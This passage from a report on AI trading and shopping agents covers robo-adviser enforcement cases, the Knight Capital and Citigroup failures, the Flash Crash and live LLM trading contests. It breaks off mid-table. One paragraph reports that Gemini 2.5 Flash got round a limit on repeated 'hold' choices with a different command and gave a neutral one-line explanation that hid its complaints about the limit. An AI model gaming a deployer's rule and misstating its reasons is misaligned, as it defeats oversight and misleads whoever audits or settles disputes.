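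On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. Less than a year later, Robinhood opened its accounts to AI agents.

### What carries over to AI agents

The dispute that began in Massachusetts has a fairly clear answer. The fiduciary duty falls on the company, so it can work even if the software is not trustworthy in the way a person is. The SEC compared what Betterment had promised with what its program did, and never had to determine the program's intent.

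AI agents could improve on robo-advisers by following up on odd answers. A concern in the 2017 guidance was questionnaires that could not do this. A language model can, but checking that it does so reliably is harder than checking that a form includes a field for the date.

#### Inspecting the program

In a case like Betterment's, an investigator can read the code of a fixed algorithm and find the line that makes it scan every other day. The algorithm makes the same trades given the same client and prices, so the investigator can rerun it with daily scans and estimate how much each client lost.

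How much cash a language-model agent holds and how often it trades depend on the model's billions of numerical weights, the deployer's instructions and whatever the agent has just read. No line of code in the model sets either one. The same request can also lead to different trades on different runs. To estimate the saver's loss, an investigator would have to decide what a properly working agent would have bought, and there may be many plausible answers.

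Regulators could test agents statistically instead. Suppose a deployer gives its agent 1,000 simulated customers who will need their money in two years but do not mention it, and the agent asks 970 of them about timing before it trades. At that 3% failure rate, if Robinhood's 200,000 agentic customers all gave similar instructions, about 6,000 would not be asked before their agent traded. A regulator would have to decide whether that was acceptable, a question that seldom arises with a questionnaire because every client sees the same form.

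A conflict like Schwab's would also be harder to find in an AI agent. A company might favour its own products through training data, a hidden instruction, or the order in which a tool lists investments. Feng and colleagues warn that robo-advisers already face conflicts that clients cannot see, from order routing and from sales of their owners' funds. Investigators would probably have to rely on comparing runs of the agent with and without the commercial tie.

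#### Keeping up with changes

After changing one setting, Betterment took more than three years to correct what it told clients. An agent's deployer may have to adapt to a new model every few months, often one supplied by another company. The SEC's suggestions on testing after modifications and overseeing outside suppliers therefore matter more for agents than they did for robo-advisers.

Enforcement would also have to be faster. The SEC penalised Wealthfront about six years after the company began making a false statement, and took about seven years in the cases of Schwab and Betterment. By then an agent's model would be long out of use, and investigators might be unable to run it unless the law required the developer to keep a copy.

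#### Limiting what the agent decides

*Robo-Advisers and the Fiduciary Duty*, a 2017 article from Duke University, argued that fiduciary duties suited robo-advisers partly because their algorithms worked only within investment advice. A program that chooses among a few index funds is limited in this way, but Claude is not, since it may also write the customer's emails the same afternoon.

One solution is to divide the work. Feng and colleagues distinguish generative AI, which is good at talking to clients, from analytical AI, which calculates portfolios. A deployer could have a language model interview the saver and explain the options, then pass the answers to a fixed algorithm that chooses the investments. Examiners could inspect the algorithm as they do now, and would only need to test whether the language model had recorded the answers correctly. Customers would have fewer investments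 to choose from, but that would matter little to someone saving for a house deposit.

#### Who would notice a fault

Robo-advisers are registered, so SEC staff can visit them, request records and question their engineers. Such examinations helped bring the Schwab and Betterment cases. But University of Pennsylvania academics argued that regulators needed new procedures for assessing the algorithms and their data, according to InvestmentNews' *Are regulators equipped to monitor robo-advisers as fiduciaries?* (2017).

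The SEC can examine Robinhood as a broker, but it cannot routinely examine an unregistered developer such as Anthropic. Customers would mostly have to notice faults in outside agents themselves. Betterment's clients had a specific promise to check, and it still took a professional adviser to spot one of the errors. A saver who tells an agent to "grow this" has no such promise to check.

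## What algorithmic trading failures show about risk controls

Betterment's coding errors went unnoticed for years. A software failure at a trading firm can cause losses of hundreds of millions of dollars in a single morning, which the firm usually bears. Regulators have investigated several such failures in detail, and their findings are the best available evidence on whether checks at the broker would limit the damage from a faulty AI agent.

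### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for SMARS because the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for retail investors' orders. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains what happened next.

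The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which left it with no way of stopping. Knight later turned on the new code with the same flag, or setting, that had been used to turn on Power Peg.

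SMARS ran on eight servers. In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code onto seven of them and missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven handled the retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not send this information to SMARS.

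Knight's faulty code handled only 212 customer orders, but in about 45 minutes it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

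Knight had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, engineers tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

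The SEC found gaps at almost every stage:

| Control | What Knight had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review of new code | One technician and no written procedure | Nobody noticed the eighth server |
| Testing of old code | No rule requiring a retest | Power Peg had lost its counter seven years earlier |
| Checks on orders leaving SMARS | No comparison with the orders coming in | Knight's other checks came before SMARS, where the fault was |
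| Price limit | A cap 9.5% away from the market price | It did not cover the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Position limit | $2 million on the account that collected the unexplained trades | It could not block orders |
| Firm-wide capital limit | No automatic limit | SMARS kept trading as the positions grew |
| Monitoring | A screen showing completed positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |
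| Emergency procedure | None | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect SMARS |

Knight's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the $2 million position limit. Senior staff could see them growing, but someone still had to work out what was wrong and switch off the right system. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not connected anything similar to SMARS.

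The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, and the firm had concluded that it complied. Its review had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified in the annual certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

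Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business had many of the automatic blocks that Knight had lacked. On a bank holiday morning, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of as the dollar value. This created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

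The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. But a price feed had failed, and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. That looked right to the trader, who expected to sell $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these at once. One of them applied to the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing price data it showed only that the value could not be found. A final screen showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

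The hard blocks did much better. The FCA's rounded figures show what stopped the orders at each stage:

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original basket | – | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once trading began | 242 | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

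Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, or 0.3% of the basket, in about 14 minutes. It didn't sell more partly because the trading program was spreading the sales over the day. The sales still coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

One more hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the firm had never introduced it in London. The London limit of $2 billion applied to each company's shares separately, so it let through 291 orders that together were worth almost 100 times as much. Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved by 5%. It raised the threshold to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change for two years.

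Human monitoring added almost nothing. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. That desk was phoning colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had spotted the mistake and cancelled the orders.

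The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that the PRA had repeatedly criticised weaknesses in Citigroup's controls since 2018. In 2020, the firm's own reviewers found that managers in its cash equities business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks. A trader who clicked through a similar pop-up that November explained that it appeared frequently.

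In January 2021 a software bug switched off Citigroup's check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months because the disabled check sent no alerts. Citigroup's system then sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single company's shares. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup did, and the system had generated more than a million orders by the time staff stopped it. Citigroup had tested its systems only one at a time, and following an order through all of them might have revealed the missing check.

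### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Knight and Citigroup each made an identifiable mistake, but much of the damage in the Flash Crash came from systems that were working as their owners intended. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC investigated the crash together and published their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* in September 2010.

Bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled markets that afternoon. According to *Crash Cart*, by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), one institution then used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it finished. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the institution's program sold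 faster.

On May 6, 2010, heavy trading made the market look healthier than it was. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, reports that orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 pm and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The price fell 5% in five minutes. It began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

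By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Trading firms told investigators that they had pulled back because they were reaching their own limits on risk, positions and losses, or because they suspected their price data was wrong. It is sensible for one firm to stop in those circumstances, but so many stopped within minutes of each other that few buyers remained. Some shares and funds traded for a penny or less, and Procter & Gamble was briefly down 36%. Most prices had recovered by the end of the day.

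Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". In a survey that June, more than 80% of US retail advisers blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading, in which programs trade within fractions of a second. *The Flash Crash*, a study of futures trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. Berman broadly agreed, but noted that these firms became net sellers of shares as prices fell, so they did not steady the market either.

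Regulators responded with pauses that applied to everyone at once. At first, trading in a large company's shares stopped if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Berman argued that firms' separate pauses had made matters worse because they began at different times.

AI agents at Robinhood could not repeat the 2010 sale on their own, since the $250 million in their accounts is around a sixteenth of that order's value. They could still have a large effect on a small company's shares if many sold together.

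The crash also shows a danger in one of the stronger protections for the saver with the house deposit, an automatic sale of everything once the account falls to $9,000. On 6 May 2010, that limit could have triggered a sale at half the shares' value minutes before the price recovered. The exchanges later cancelled only trades at least 60% away from pre-crash prices, so a sale at half price would have stood. A broker could set a minimum price for the automatic sale, but the shares might then not sell at all in a genuine collapse.

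### Applying the lessons to personal agents

#### Changes to the software

Knight's losses and Citigroup's missing duplicate check both began with software changes that nobody tested properly. AI agents may change more often, and several companies can make the changes. The developer can replace the model, the deployer can edit its instructions and the broker can update its tools, each without telling the others.

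Suppose a broker changes its order tool so that the number in an order means shares instead of dollars. An agent that still relies on the old description tries to buy $50 of a stock priced at $200 a share. It orders 50 shares for $10,000 and spends the user's whole house deposit. Citigroup made the same mistake on a larger scale. Checking that the account holds enough money would not catch the error, but a $2,000 limit on each order would.

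Ordinary language can cause the same error without any change to the software. A saver who types "buy 50 of company A" could mean dollars or shares, whereas Citigroup's trader had two labelled boxes to choose between. Testing an agent therefore has to cover every step from the typed sentence to the order the broker receives, and the agent should ask the user which meaning they intended when an instruction has two plausible readings.

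An agent might also repeat an order because it never received the broker's confirmation, much as SMARS kept trading after it had filled Knight's customers' orders. The broker can prevent this by holding a second identical order until the customer approves it.

#### Warnings that nobody acts on

Knight and Citigroup employed people to watch their trading, but warnings still did not stop the faulty orders. A saver has no risk desk and relies on phone notifications. Even professionals handling billions of dollars come to treat constant warnings as routine, much as Claude Code's users nearly always approve its permission requests.

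Hard blocks are more reliable, but someone has to set and review the limits. Citigroup had staff to do this and still left an emergency setting in place for two years. Few savers will manage their limits better, so the broker should set cautious limits by default and ask customers who raise them to confirm the change after a few months.

#### Limits on each account

Knight's limit applied to one account and could not stop the firm's trading, and Citigroup's applied to individual orders rather than the whole basket. Limits on personal agents could leave a similar gap, because a fault may cost each customer little but add up to a large total loss. If a bad update cost 200,000 customers $240 each, a $300 daily loss limit on each account would never trigger, even though the total would be $48 million, the same as Citigroup's loss.

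Someone would need to add up the same agent's activity across accounts. A broker can do this for its own customers. The deployer of an outside agent might see its activity at several brokers but may have no legal duty to look. India's order tags would let an exchange add up the activity across brokers.

The broker would also need to decide in advance when to disconnect an agent, for example if it suddenly placed ten times its usual number of orders. Knight's engineers had to make that decision during the crisis. Individual customers can disconnect their own agents, but some will be asleep and none can see other people's accounts.

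#### Who loses the money

Knight's trading loss was about 38 times its penalty, so the risk of such a loss gave it a far stronger reason than the fine to maintain good controls, yet its controls still failed. A broker has less reason than Knight had to look for faults in accounts run by AI agents, because the customers bear the losses and the broker may earn revenue from the extra trades.

Risk controls would work better alongside a rule that made the broker or provider pay for certain errors, such as duplicated orders and wrong quantities. For these errors, an arbitrator could compare the order with the customer's instruction and calculate what the mistake cost. The arbitrator would not have to decide whether the investment was suitable, which is the main problem with refunding bad investments.

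### Harms that order checks miss

Pre-trade controls are good at catching runaway orders, duplicates, wrong quantities and prices far from the market. These cases may make the controls look less effective than they are, because regulators write long reports about failures but not about the bad orders that brokers block every day. Most of the controls that would have stopped the Knight and Citigroup failures were simple. The SEC thought Knight could have prevented its losses by having someone double-check the new code.

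None of these controls would have checked whether a trade was a good idea. If Citigroup's trader had entered $58 million in the right field, the orders could have gone through even if selling those shares was a mistake. The three limits on the saver's $10,000 account had the same weakness.

Conflicts of interest are just as hard to catch this way. Every purchase in Schwab's robo-adviser portfolios could have passed a check on price and size, even though the cash holdings earned money for Schwab. A broker that tracked turnover might notice an agent that traded too much, but not one that traded twice a year and always chose the fund that paid the agent's provider.

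## How agents behave when they trade in live markets

Checks on orders leave the choice of investments to the agent, so a customer's results depend largely on how well the agent chooses. Since autumn 2025, start-ups and researchers have tested agents' choices by giving several language models the same amount of money and the same instructions and letting them trade. Many of these tests lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to measure skill but long enough to show how often an agent trades, how much risk it takes and whether it follows its own plans.

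### Alpha Arena

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1, a start-up whose main business is a system for building trading agents. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade six cryptocurrencies, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Every two or three minutes, each model received new prices, trading volumes and account details, and replied with an order or a decision to wait. It could bet on prices rising or falling and use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it. All six models had the same prompt and received no news or human help.

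Four of the six AI models in a crypto trading contest lost money. Qwen3-Max finished $2,232 ahead and DeepSeek $489 ahead, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the same closing balances for these two models but different ones for the four that lost money. Both articles report that GPT-5 came last and lost about 60%.

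A week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) compared the models with a program that traded the same currencies at random, with similar leverage and frequency. The random program matched the best model's profit at that point about 10% of the time. If six such programs had traded independently, there would have been an almost 50% chance that at least one did that well. The final results looked no better than random trading either.

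The models differed more clearly in their habits. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, or 13% of its starting money, in 16 days, while Claude made 38 trades. In trial runs before the contest, the models had taken so many small profits that fees erased the gains. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require a plan for closing each position and to encourage fewer, larger trades, so the contest counts come from models that had already been encouraged to trade less often.

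An agent can manage a trade with discipline even when the trade is unsuitable for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about $10,260 in its account when it took a $67,000 bitcoin position and set an automatic sale to limit the loss to about $1,000. It kept to its plan through 443 more checks over almost 16 hours, until the price reached its target and it made about $1,800. Without the automatic sale, a 3% fall in bitcoin would have cost it about a fifth of the account. No careful adviser would have made this trade with a client's house deposit.

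Nof1 also found that small details could confuse the models. When the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained the order. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models hesitate. One Qwen model set itself a target of a 0.5% gain, miscalculated the price, noticed the mistake and then kept the position instead of taking the profit.

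In a trial version, Nof1 did not allow its test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose "hold" more than three times in a row. The model used a different command to reset the count and went back to holding. Its one-line explanation for this was neutral, but its longer internal reasoning included complaints about the limit. Anyone settling a dispute with only the short explanation would have been misled about why the agent acted.

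#### The second round

For the next round, Nof1 entered eight models in four two-week contests on US technology stocks, with $10,000 per model in each. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by ThinkAdvisor, that the models together lost about a third of the $320,000 and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. One of the contests called for high leverage, so the same models would probably lose less in an ordinary account.

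Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a contest where the models could see how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, about 11 a day, while Qwen made 1,418, about 100 a day, under the same prompt.

Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated system of data and tools around them. Nof1's business is providing such a system, so he has a reason to say this, but he was also describing the poor results of his own contest.

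### The University of Hong Kong's currency test

A longer test began in April 2026. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports six weeks of results for ten models that traded major currencies, precious metals and the S&P 500 index. Each model started with $100,000 and received the same live market data.

The school calls this "live trading" but does not say whether the money was real. It mentions live data but no broker or real orders, and ten real accounts would have needed $1 million, so the money seems more likely to have been simulated. This matters because a simulation may let an agent buy at a price that would have moved before a real order went through.

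The school is also inconsistent about which model did best. It ranks Alibaba's Qwen first in its main findings, with a gain of 9.9%, but in its discussion of risk it says Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the strongest return. DeepSeek did worst, losing 15.1%, although an earlier version had been one of the two winners in Alpha Arena's first season.

As in Alpha Arena, the number of trades varied widely. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000, while Grok made about 200. HKU Business School found that neither more trading nor more risk reliably led to higher returns.

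### Why a few weeks prove little

The Sharpe ratio measures return in relation to risk. Suppose an agent earns 15% a year more than cash would, and its returns typically vary by 15 percentage points from year to year:

Sharpe ratio = 15% ÷ 15% = 1

That would be very good for an investor over many years. To check that it wasn't luck, a statistician would divide the average return by the uncertainty in that average, which gives the t-statistic. A value of about 2 is the usual minimum for ruling out luck. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the time observed, so after T years:

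t = 15% ÷ (15% ÷ √T) = √T

For an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1, the t-statistic is therefore just the square root of the number of years.

| Length of test | t-statistic if the Sharpe ratio is 1 | Sharpe ratio needed for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as in Alpha Arena | 0.2 | 10 |
| Six weeks, as in Hong Kong | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| One year | 1 | 2 |
| Four years | 2 | 1 |

A skilled agent would need about four years to demonstrate its skill, and developers replace their models long before then. Recording returns every minute instead of every day would not help, because the same few weeks of market movements would still determine the result. The formula assumes that skill and risk stay constant and that one day's return doesn't affect the next, so real tests may take longer.

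Contests also draw attention to the winner, which may only have been lucky. If ten agents with no skill competed and their results were independent, the best would have a t-statistic of about 1.5 on average. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests and found at least one profitable model in each, according to ThinkAdvisor. Luck alone would probably produce that result. The typical model made money in only two of the contests.

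Short contests are equally poor evidence that an agent has no skill, since a good investor can easily lose money in two weeks. But they can show that an agent trades too much. Gemini's fees, for example, did not depend on which way the market moved.

### What newer tests have found

Researchers can avoid waiting four years by replaying past markets, as long as the agent does not see future news or remember what happened. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models this way in November. The models traded shares in 56 large US companies during the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. They saw each headline only after its publication time, and many runs hid the companies' names and the dates.

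"Beta" in the title means returns from simply holding the market, and "alpha" means the remaining returns, which are attributed to skill. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error that only just included zero. In 2026, a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%, while the models' averages ranged from a loss of 0.6% to a gain of 8.1%. Part of the gap is because the agents held a lot of cash, but their trades also did no better than trades in randomly chosen companies from the same industry on the same day.

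Wang's results also show how much luck still affects outcomes after a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The 95% range for a single run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, as the formula above predicts.

The tests included fairly recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but only small or mid-sized ones. The most capable models might do better, though general ability has so far been a poor guide to trading results. Yu, Li and You (2025) followed 21 models through 50 days of live markets in *LiveTradeBench* and found that those with higher general scores did not reliably earn more. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between explaining finance well and trading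 profitably in a contest with simulated money. A Robinhood customer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic models therefore can't learn much from their reputations about how well they will trade.

Results from betting and options are no better. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet on a simulated season of English football, using real odds from 2023–24. Every model lost money on average over five attempts. GPT-5.4 lost the least, at 8%, and only three of the 25 attempts made a profit. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made it harder to profit than it would be with shares. But the agents only had to place one bet on each match day, which could be for a penny, so a model that recognised it had no advantage could have kept nearly all its money.

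KellyBench dates from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its results are weak evidence of how well today's agents would bet. The ability to recognise when not to trade is still worth testing in each new model. In September, *LiveOption* (2026) reported that typical returns from trading options were negative in every task. When the agents could not see the current state of their portfolios, their average worst fall in portfolio value roughly tripled. This matters to deployers because they decide what account information an agent receives.

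Language models show some signs of progress on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs a fund using language models, gave ten models company filings and analysts' forecasts and asked them to predict the direction of earnings estimates. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time for the last quarter of 2025, the best result up to then. The firm's head, Doug Clinton, told Bloomberg that models tended to improve with each release.

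Public tests may also miss the best systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that people whose agents start making money will keep quiet about it. If so, public results would understate how well AI can trade, though not necessarily how well the agents available to ordinary customers can.

### Results from users' own agents

Robinhood has published how many customers use agents and how much those agents trade, but not how much the customers have gained or lost. The closest substitute is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which describes results from two cryptocurrency platforms where people set up their own agents. DX Research Group runs both platforms and reported the results itself. They are mostly unflattering to the group's own products, which makes them more believable.

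On the first platform, users put real money into 3,505 accounts for a 21-day tournament in February and March 2026. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes and internet trends. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the typical account lost about half its value. Yet users withdrew 92% of their total deposits, probably because the larger accounts did much better or a few big winners offset many small losers. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it again cost about 4.6% even if its price didn't change.

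The second platform opened in June, and its users created more than 500 agents, mostly trading with simulated money at live prices. In mid-August, 15% of the agents active that week were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human customers on the exchange whose prices the platform used. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may have favoured successful traders.

The agents' biggest fault was ignoring how risky each investment was. They typically used leverage of five times, so a 20% fall would wipe out the money behind a position. They used the same leverage for the least volatile investments as for the most volatile. The exchange forced an agent out of a position when its money had almost run out. These forced closures affected only 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades.

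The user's settings largely determined the leverage. Agents told to follow rising or falling prices and set to trade as often as possible accounted for about 62% of the forced closures but only about 11% of positions. No agent with the same strategy and a lower frequency setting had a forced closure. The user therefore has some responsibility, but each user saw only one account, while a deployer could see the pattern in its own records and warn people before they chose those settings.

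The group told agents to calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents that did so still took positions of the same size, and had forced closures more often. An automatic sale after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have worked better. Applied to the same positions, it would have improved results by about 0.39% per position, mostly by avoiding the largest losses, though the agents would still not have been profitable.

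These users speculated with leverage or on memecoins, so their losses are a poor estimate of what Robinhood's customers should expect. The findings about settings and automatic limits are more likely to apply to those customers, because they concern how a deployer builds the product.

### What this means for a duty of care

An adviser can meet a duty of care without beating the market, which most professional fund managers fail to do over time. The tests are therefore more useful as evidence about risk and costs than about skill.

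#### Excessive trading

Suppose the saver's agent made 1,418 trades in two weeks, as Qwen did. If half were purchases of $100 each, they would total $70,900. On a $10,000 account, that is a turnover of about 7 in two weeks, while FINRA treats an annual turnover of 6 as a warning sign.

Better models would not make frequent trading harmless. Before costs, investors as a group earn exactly what the market earns, so one investor's profit from skilful trading comes at someone else's expense. If every customer's agent improved at the same rate, trading costs could still leave all the customers worse off. To justify frequent trading, a provider would need to show that it helped the customer after costs, and the evidence so far does not support that.

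#### Inconsistent decisions

Two savers might give the same agent the same instruction and get very different portfolios. Wang's agents held an average of 57% of their money in shares during 2026, but individual runs across the three periods ranged from 2% to 98%. Those runs used different models and markets, so the range is wider than one product's customers would see. If shares fell by a third, a $10,000 account would lose about $67 with 2% in shares and almost $3,270 with 98%.

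Barton and colleagues measured inconsistency more directly by giving models the same market situation three times and requiring them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in at least 90%. The changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the choices, and the researchers point out that one instruction can reasonably lead to several different trades.

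That is a fair defence when all the choices suit the customer. Two cautious funds could both be right for the house deposit. But if an agent usually picks a savings product and occasionally buys a small technology company, its average result could look fine while some savers lose money they can't replace. A provider would therefore have to test whether nearly every run, as well as the average, stays within the customer's limits.

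#### Rules that agents can follow

Some of the evidence is encouraging. All six of Wang's models lost less than the market on average in 2022 because they held a lot of cash. In a separate experiment, Wang added a single rule that the agent keep 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points.

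A deployer could easily add a rule like that once it knew when the customer needed the money. Because agents can get around written rules, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the holding limit, the broker could also enforce the most important ones. For the saver, the broker might block purchases that would put more than a tenth of the account into shares. An agent doesn't need to be good at picking investments to stay within such a limit.

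### Would everyone's agent make the same trade?

Regulators also worry about herding, in which many investors buy or sell the same thing at once. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that agents could follow one another faster than any earlier trading system, according to Adoni. Nine of the ten brokers and platforms in Adoni's count accept Claude, but that does not mean most customers use it or that their agents would make the same trades.

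The live contests give some reason to doubt that AI agents will all trade alike. In Alpha Arena's second round, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini also bet on falling ones, and Qwen used high leverage. Yu and colleagues also found distinct investment styles among their models. Such differences can steady a market, because some agents buy while others sell.

However, these were mostly differences between models. Customers who all use one model may behave more alike, and the memecoin tournament is the best evidence of this. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within an hour. Over the three weeks, their portfolios also became more similar, perhaps partly because the tournament periodically removed the weakest coin, leaving fewer to choose from. Robinhood's customers can pick from thousands of companies and write very different instructions, so their agents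 would probably herd less.

Different models can also react alike to the same news. In Wang's tests, all five models that traded regularly preferred companies with good headlines. In the replay of the 2020 crash, the agents on average cut their shares from 69% of their money at the market's peak to 14% at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had bought back only part of what they had sold. The tests ran separately, so the agents weren't copying each other. Many traders each trying to protect themselves can make a fall worse, as happened in the Flash Crash.

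The deployer's design can cause herding too. Agents on DX Research Group's second platform saw a short list of the investments that had risen most, fallen most or been traded most. They chose the third-biggest riser about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Using different models would not solve this if they all saw the same list. A deployer could also steer thousands of customers by selling a place on the list, without changing the model.

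Herding would matter most in small companies' shares. If the same proportion of Robinhood's 200,000 agentic customers as in the memecoin tournament each bought $100 of one company's shares within an hour, the orders would total about $9 million, more than a day's trading in many small companies' shares. The last customers to buy could pay an inflated price even though each $100 order looked safe on its own.

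## How agents behave when they buy and negotiate for users

Suppose the saver's agent pays $580 for a hotel room when a similar one costs $420. Three different failures could produce the same receipt. The agent may have compared the rooms badly, which is incompetence. Its provider may have set it up to favour hotels that pay commission, which is disloyalty. Or the agent may have ignored the saver's $500 limit, which is exceeding the mandate.

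A duty of care would make the provider test how well its agent compares rooms, but stopping the agent from favouring partners takes a duty of loyalty or a ban on commissions. A duty of loyalty is not enough on its own because even a loyal adviser makes honest mistakes, as Erickson points out. When the agent exceeds its mandate, a card limit or a refund rule can work even if no one finds out why it did so.

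### How agents choose from a page of products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop. The researchers came from Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, in two rows of four, and the agent had to pick a good one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure how much each feature affected the choice. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made just under 4,000 choices.

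In simpler tests, these models almost always obeyed an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand. They did worse when they had to notice on their own that one product was better. When two products differed only slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it about 29% of the time. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

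Position on the page strongly affected which products the models chose. Claude chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, while Gemini tended to favour the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and they still favoured certain positions when they received a plain list instead of a web page.

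The table shows how labels changed the chance that an agent would choose a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The last column gives the price increase that the "Overall Pick" label would offset.

| Model | With "Sponsored" label | With "Overall Pick" label | Price rise offset |
|---|---|---|---|
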